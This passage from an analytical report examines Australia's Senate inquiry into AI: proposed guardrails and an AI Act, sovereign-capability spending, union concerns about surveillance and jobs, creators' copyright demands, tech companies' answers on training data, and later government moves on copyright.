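Over three-quarters of the cheaper estimate is therefore for "ancillary" costs, which the committee did not break down. Some of these, such as specialist staff and preparing data, may not fall in proportion to the number of servers, which could explain why ancillary costs take up a larger share than in the bigger project. But if they were in the same proportion to server costs in both projects, adapting a model would cost only about A$40 million. The comparison does show that adaptation is much cheaper, but the A$100 million figure is a weak basis for a budget.

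Even the cheaper project would have been a big step for Australia, whose 2024 budget provided A$39.9 million over five years for AI policy and adoption. The A$1 billion would have bought roughly the computing power used to train a model that was already on sale. But researchers and companies could have used the servers for other things after training. That supports van den Hengel's argument about infrastructure, although AI chips become outdated quickly.

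### What the committee recommended

The committee's first recommendation was a new AI Act for the whole economy (option 3). It also saw merit in a framework law, but rejected option 1, regulating each field separately, because this would create inconsistencies and leave gaps, and Parliament might have to keep amending many different laws as AI changed. The committee accepted that a new Act could duplicate existing rules and asked the government to minimise this. It still wanted changes to particular laws, including workplace safety law.

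A less convincing reason for an AI Act was that it would fit with approaches in Europe, Canada, Britain and the United States. The EU and the American state of Colorado had passed AI laws, but Canada's bill was still before its parliament, and Britain's new government had only said it intended to introduce one. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025, and President Trump revoked the main American executive order on AI the same month.

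The second recommendation was to define high-risk uses by principles, with an open-ended list of examples. A list alone could soon be out of date, and businesses might not be able to tell from principles alone whether the law applied to them. The Law Council and the Tech Council had supported this combination.

The third recommendation was to put general-purpose models on the list. Like the department, the committee mentioned the wide range of possible applications, but most of its reasons concerned the companies. It cited their secrecy, market power, poor record on accountability, use of copyrighted and personal data, and avoidance of the committee's questions. Its independent evidence of secrecy included Stanford University's 2024 transparency index, which gave GPT-4 49 out of 100, Google's Gemini 47 and Amazon's Titan 41. The committee did not cite catastrophic risks as a reason, although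 it worried about them elsewhere in its report.

Not all of these reasons support the remedy. The guardrails would make companies disclose more about their data and testing, but would do little about market power. They could increase it if smaller rivals found compliance harder. The committee argued that firms able to afford these models could afford to comply. But its recommendation was not limited to large firms, and the department's draft definition of a developer included anyone who adapts a model. An Australian company or university that adapted a foreign model might therefore have had the same duties as Google. The committee also did not settle the University of Sydney's question about systems built on these models.

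On investment, the committee agreed with the Productivity Commission that Australia should concentrate on specialised models and products built on other people's general-purpose models. Its fourth recommendation was that the government keep increasing support for sovereign capability, focusing on Australia's existing strengths and First Nations perspectives. The committee did not name an amount, and it did not want the government to back a general-purpose model.

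McGrath and Reynolds, in their *Dissenting report*, would accept an AI Act only as a "last resort", to fill gaps that amendments to existing laws could not. They relied on the evidence of DIGI, the Financial Services Council and the Governance Institute, and argued that an Act would harm productivity. They also thought that sufficiently robust principles would make a list of high-risk uses redundant. That is logically right, but it overlooks that a list would save businesses from working out how the principles apply.

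The two senators called the government's inaction on AI "a disgrace". Their own approach could also have been slow, because the government would have had to find out what amendments could achieve before turning to an Act. They agreed with the majority that sovereign capability was important.

The Greens made four further recommendations. The Australian Government later dealt with them under data centres, AI capability, work, copyright and automated decisions, rather than under AI safety and regulation. This suggests that the recommendations were not mainly about the form of an AI law.

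### What happened to the guardrails

Ed Husic, then the industry minister, had said the government would legislate for the guardrails "as soon as we can", according to TechRepublic's *Australia Proposes Mandatory Guardrails for AI*. But the National AI Plan of December 2025 made existing laws the foundation of Australia's approach. The government repeated this position in its April 2026 response to the committee. It answered the first three recommendations together with several others, without saying whether it accepted or rejected them, and did not mention the ten guardrails.

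This is closest to what DIGI and the other industry groups had asked for, and does not go as far as option 1, which would have written the guardrails into existing laws. The government has instead dealt with some specific harms. In 2024 it amended the criminal code to clarify that the offences for sharing sexual material without consent cover AI-generated images. It has also promised a "digital duty of care" that would require technology companies to prevent a range of online harms. These measures may help people whom AI has already harmed, or stop particular abuses, but they do not create a general duty to test high-risk AI before selling it.

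The government followed the committee more closely on investment. It is concentrating on specialised AI for fields such as health care, agriculture and manufacturing, and has announced grant rounds in 2026 and 2027 for partnerships between businesses and researchers. But the A$1 billion it listed as available for critical technologies and the A$17 million for centres to help smaller businesses were already in the department's proposals of September 2024.

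## What did unions and creative workers ask for, and how did the technology companies answer?

Unions wanted employers to consult workers before bringing in AI, and wanted workplace safety law to cover the harm it might do. Creative workers wanted AI developers to get permission before training on their work, pay for it and disclose what they had used. Amazon, Google and Meta told senators that they trained their models on publicly available information, but left many detailed questions unanswered. The committee mostly sided with the workers. The government has since ruled out a copyright exception for AI training, though by late 2026 it was considering other schemes that could let developers use Australian work without asking each owner.

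### Jobs, rosters and surveillance

The Victorian Trades Hall Council, which represents unions in Victoria, warned of job losses in industries from trucking to legal services. The Finance Sector Union thought people with less education would suffer most and were unlikely to get the new jobs AI created. The Media, Entertainment & Arts Alliance (MEAA) thought AI was less likely to cause mass unemployment than to increase competition for low-paid work, which would push wages down further. Automation could also remove the simple tasks that trainees learn a trade by doing.

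The unions had firmer evidence about how employers already use software to manage people. The Shop, Distributive and Allied Employees' Association, a retail union, described rostering apps that notify staff of changes without the proper consultation that the law and many workplace agreements require. Casual workers have to keep checking the app for extra shifts, and people with caring duties have less control over their hours. A rostering app could do all this without AI, so a rule that covered only AI might miss part of the problem.

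Trades Hall was most worried about surveillance. It listed keystroke and email monitoring and the collection of data on workers' emotions, and warned that employers could use AI to estimate how likely someone was to take industrial action. It also said that Amazon's warehouse workers often got warnings for taking too long in the bathroom. The Senate committee added that France's data protection authority had fined Amazon €32 million for "excessively intrusive" monitoring in warehouses. Amazon replied that it did not use that technology in Australia and would support "reasonable limits" on surveillance.

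The Australian Nursing and Midwifery Federation expected redundancies in health care and feared that poorer patients would get automated care while richer ones still saw a person. Its federal secretary, Annie Butler, was happy to have AI as a "copilot" if clinicians stayed in charge. The Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU) also saw good uses, such as helping people with disabilities take part in work by programming robot waiters.

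### The case for using safety law

Joseph Mitchell, the ACTU's assistant secretary, wanted workers to have clear rights to information, consultation and negotiation when AI affected their jobs. Several witnesses thought Australia's work health and safety laws were a good model. These laws require employers to identify risks, remove or minimise them, and consult workers. People can also stop work if they face serious and imminent danger. Trades Hall wanted the laws to recognise the psychological risks of AI surveillance, so that employers would have to consider the stress of constant monitoring.

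The Human Rights Law Centre and two Australian technology firms, Trellis Data and QuintessenceLabs, also supported the safety model. Michael Gately, who runs Trellis Data, compared harmful AI to a defective car, which the manufacturer must fix and pay compensation for. His approach would put the duty on the developer, while the unions were mainly concerned with the employer.

The evidence that consultation makes AI safer was fairly weak. The ACTU cited data showing that workplaces with AI had fewer hazards, such as heavy loads and long hours, if they also had unions, works councils or safety committees. But those workplaces may have been safer before they adopted AI. Trades Hall contrasted Swedish mines, which involved workers in automation and protected jobs, with British manufacturers that laid people off too quickly and had to rehire them months later. This comparison is more relevant,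 though the two examples come from different industries.

There was better evidence that workers were often not consulted. Nicholas Davis of the Human Technology Institute said his group's research in nursing, retail and the public service had found that workers were "invisible bystanders".

### The employers' reply

The Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry argued that AI would improve many more jobs than it replaced. It cited an International Labour Organization estimate that AI could fully automate 2.3 per cent of the world's jobs and boost 13 per cent. It also cited a World Economic Forum finding that half of employers expected AI to create jobs. The Business Council of Australia is not on the list of submissions, but the committee quoted an article by the council's chief executive and the head of Google Australia, who wrote that AI let people "work smarter not harder".

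The Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, saw the most potential in services, which provide about 90 per cent of Australian jobs. It cited the same A$115 billion figure as Microsoft, but warned that reliable forecasts were hard to make.

The unions and employers could both be right. If the 2.3 per cent figure held for Australia, more than 300,000 jobs would be lost, and higher productivity would not guarantee that the people who lost them shared in the gains. Both sides wanted retraining. Bernie Smith of the retail union accepted that AI would displace some workers, and wanted employers to train them for new roles instead of making them redundant.

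In its reply to the committee, the Australian Government cited a 2025 study by its labour market adviser, Jobs and Skills Australia, which estimated that only 4 per cent of workers were in occupations highly exposed to automation. The adviser did not expect the most significant effects for at least a decade. But it based the study on the capabilities of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Much more capable models were on sale by the time the government replied, so the study is a poor guide to how long workers have to adapt.

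### What creative workers wanted

Many creative workers were already using AI, but most were worried about it. In surveys, 22 per cent of MEAA members and 40 per cent of respondents from the National Association for the Visual Arts said they used it. The Australian Writers' Guild found that 94 per cent of respondents expected AI to harm their livelihoods. In a report by the consultancy Goldmedia for APRA AMCOS, which collects royalties for songwriters, 82 per cent of music creators said AI might stop them making a living.

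These figures measure fears rather than lost income, and the groups behind them were campaigning on the issue. A survey for Creative Australia, the government's arts body, found more mixed views, with 43 per cent of composers and 29 per cent of writers saying they thought AI would increase their own earning opportunities.

The Australian Society of Authors said that AI-generated books cost very little to make, so large numbers of them would make human authors harder to find and lower the price readers expected to pay. The society and the visual artists' association also worried about fake Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander art, which AI makes faster to produce. The National Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Music Office warned that lost income from art would harm the health of whole communities.

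The most basic request was that developers get permission before training AI models on creative works. Developers copy huge numbers of works to train a model, and copyright normally gives the owner control over copying. Australian law has exceptions for purposes such as research, criticism and parody, if the use is fair. The Australian Copyright Council thought training was unlikely to qualify, because the resulting product competes with the original works. The committee agreed that unlicensed training probably infringed Australian copyright, and wrote that it should be unlawful if it was not already. Copyright law is national, so a developer that did all its copying in the United States might not have broken Australian law.

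Several screen guilds wanted developers to pay once to train on a work and again when a model used it to produce something commercially successful. They argued that AI could write a good screenplay only by copying good screenplays. The second payment would be much harder to arrange, because a model draws on an enormous number of works and it is difficult to tell how much any one of them contributed to a particular script.

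Creators are unlikely to receive either payment if they cannot find out what developers used, so the MEAA wanted public summaries of training data. The Australian Recording Industry Association also wanted transparency, partly so that owners could enforce their rights.

Imitation is a separate problem, because copyright protects particular works, not an artist's style or the sound of a voice. The Australian Association of Voice Actors said that companies were already cloning members' voices without consent, and compared a voice to a line of Microsoft's code. Mitchell told senators that creative workers should not need "the power and resources of Scarlett Johansson" to protect their voices. Johansson had complained that a ChatGPT voice sounded like hers.

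Even a licence might not protect performers who had signed broad contracts years earlier. David Shoebridge, for the Greens, wrote that many witnesses had described companies interpreting old contracts as permission for AI uses, including voice cloning. He recommended guidance to stop this unfair use of contracts.

### The case for looser copyright

The Copyright Advisory Group, which represents schools and technical colleges, wanted Australia to relax its copyright law. The group thought Australian AI was at a disadvantage because American developers could argue in court that training was "fair use", a flexible exception that Australia lacks. Nicole Foster of Amazon Web Services warned that strict rules could leave models with too little Australian material to represent the country's culture.

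The Copyright Agency, which collects licence fees for writers and artists, replied that developers could already license plenty of material. It pointed out that Britain had recently rejected a broader exception and that more than 24 copyright cases were under way against AI developers in the United States. It was therefore still in dispute whether the American rules were so permissive.

The software lobby BSA asked for copyright to protect works that people make with AI's help. Screen Producers Australia was concerned that the law did not say how much human authorship a work needed to qualify for copyright. A creator could want clearer protection for such works and still oppose training AI on unlicensed works.

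### What the companies told senators

Senators questioned Amazon, Google and Meta at hearings, then sent them written questions. All three said that they trained their AI models on publicly available information and that website owners could use a robots.txt file to ask automated programs not to copy their sites. This does not help an author whose book somebody else has put online, because only the website's owner can edit the file.

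Matt Levey, Amazon's head of public policy in Australia, told the hearing that the company used a "limited number" of Alexa voice recordings from people's homes to improve the service. He promised to find out what proportion of recordings it used, but the committee never received the figure. In writing, Amazon referred senators to its terms of use and privacy policy, but the committee found that these did not answer most of its questions about Alexa. Asked whether it trained AI on material from Kindle, Audible and Prime Video, Amazon wrote that "we don't disclose specific sources of our training data". It gave the same answer about unlicensed copyrighted works, adding that it respected the rights of creators.

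Google was more forthcoming on some points. Tulsee Doshi, a product director, said that by default, Google did not train its models on Cloud and Workspace customers' data. When senators asked about Gmail and Google Books, she said Google trained them on public information from the web. The committee then sent Google a list of 28 products and asked which had supplied user data. Google repeated that it used only publicly available data and referred the committee to its privacy policy.

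The committee considered this unclear, which is only partly fair. Google's answer, if accurate, ruled out training on private emails. But YouTube videos are public, and Google declined to say whether it trained on copyrighted material from YouTube.

Lucinda Longcroft, Google's policy director for Australia, defended training AI models on copyrighted works. She argued that models trained without them would lack information about modern events and social issues, because copyright generally lasts for at least 70 years after an author's death. The committee described her as conceding that Google used such works without permission or payment.

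Meta confirmed that it had trained its AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts dating back to 2007. Senators asked whether anyone posting in 2007 could have knowingly agreed to this. Melinda Claybaugh, Meta's privacy policy director, replied, "I can't speak to what people did or did not know." Meta said it did not use the accounts of people under 18, but did not say whether it used photos that parents had posted of their children, or posts that adult users had made as children. It also did not answer a question about private messages on Messenger and WhatsApp.

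Meta wrote that it had used too much data to document each item, and that it was "impossible to definitively know" whether a particular item was protected by copyright. That is plausible for a random web page but much less convincing for books. Meta was facing American lawsuits over a collection of more than 200,000 pirated books, up to 18,000 of them Australian.

The committee accused the companies of "evading" its questions and called their argument about representing Australian culture "farcical", because they were investing for profit. The record supports much of the criticism about evasion, especially for Amazon and Meta. But refusing to answer does not prove that a company used the data, and a company facing lawsuits has good legal reasons to say little about copyright. Those reasons explain Meta's silence on private messages less easily.

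The second criticism is weaker, because a company can want to make money and still be right that its model would have less information about Australia without Australian works. But this only supports using the works, and doesn't show that companies should get them free.

Adobe says it trained its image generator, Firefly, on licensed images, including its own stock library, and on works whose copyright has expired. After its July appearance, Adobe sent written answers about image licensing and Firefly's use of public domain images. The committee did not mention Adobe in its chapter on creative work, although Firefly was a useful counterexample to the idea that developers cannot avoid unlicensed material. A large language model would be harder to build this way, since few companies own a comparable library of text.

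### What the committee recommended

The Coalition senators, McGrath and Reynolds, responded to each of the six recommendations on work and creators.

| Recommendation | Coalition senators' response |
|---|---|
| **5.** Treat AI that affects people's rights at work as high-risk | Opposed |
| **6.** Apply work health and safety law to AI | Supported for "legitimate" safety risks |
| **7.** Consult workers and employers on further rules | Supported, but opposed making businesses consult staff about using AI |
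| **8.** Keep consulting creators about the "theft" of their work | Opposed breaches of copyright |
| **9.** Make developers disclose, license and pay for copyrighted training data | Asked developers to be open, without saying whether the law should compel them |
| **10.** Consult urgently on payment for commercial AI outputs | Supported |

Recommendation 5 was that uses of AI affecting workers' rights should count as high-risk. The Coalition senators objected that not every use of AI by "people at work" is high-risk, though the committee had not said it was. The committee did interpret effects on workers' rights broadly. The industry department thought payroll software was probably low-risk, but the committee disagreed because an error could leave someone underpaid.

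The unions got less of what they asked for on surveillance. The committee left the question of new privacy rights at work to a House of Representatives inquiry, and McGrath and Reynolds rejected Trades Hall's view that monitoring keystrokes and emails was "dehumanising".

The inquiry made a clear recommendation to creators' benefit on AI training, but recommended only more consultation on payment for outputs. None of the six recommendations specifically covered the imitation of voices or likenesses. David Pocock wanted the government to act faster and urgently introduce a bill to strengthen copyright and clarify how it applied to generative AI. He also wanted money for enforcement and a copyright register.

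### What has happened since

The government has not yet given the unions the safety rules they wanted. Its 2026 reply to the committee said that Safe Work Australia, the national safety policy body, was considering AI in a review of the model safety laws, and that any recommendations would go to ministers. The government also promised to keep discussing AI with unions and employers, and supported an inquiry into whether minimum employment standards suited the changing nature of work.

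In October 2025 the government announced that it would not consider a text and data mining exception to copyright, which would let developers train AI on protected works without permission or payment. That decision favoured creators, but the government's reply did not commit to making developers disclose their training data. It listed three subjects under consultation: licensing, the status of AI-generated material, and cheaper ways to enforce copyright, such as a small claims forum.

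AI companies kept pressing for a copyright carve-out. In July 2026, *Australia AI copyright fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that companies including Anthropic were linking billions of dollars of data-centre investment to it, and that the governing Labor Party was split. In a speech two days later, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, rejected the companies' demands for free content. AdNews' *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives* (2026) quotes him as saying that no company should train AI on Australian work "without the artist's control". In the same speech he proposed mandatory power and water rules for large data centres, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026), but left copyright reform unresolved.

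That September, *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (Information Age, 2026) reported a leak revealing that ministers were considering ways to allow training on local content. Creators' and publishers' groups have since described several options in letters to Albanese. The News/Media Alliance (2026) objected to a "safe harbor" that would protect developers if they paid into a fund or signed a set number of licensing deals. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026) listed statutory licensing, where the law permits a use in return for payment, and extended collective licensing, where one body can license works even for owners who have not joined it. These groups oppose the changes, and the government had not released any draft law as of 2 November, so the details could be different.

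The News/Media Alliance called the proposals a text and data mining exception "in all but name". This exaggerates on payment, since developers would have to contribute something, but is more accurate on permission. The screen guilds had wanted creators to have both. A statutory licence could pay creators while removing their right to refuse, and with it much of their power to negotiate a price.

A former chair of Australia's competition regulator has also asked the government to reconsider its AI copyright proposals. Australasian Lawyer's *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (2026) reports that he preferred licensing negotiations or court intervention, and warned of a constitutional challenge. The Australian constitution requires "just terms" when federal law acquires property, so a challenge might depend on whether creators were paid enough.
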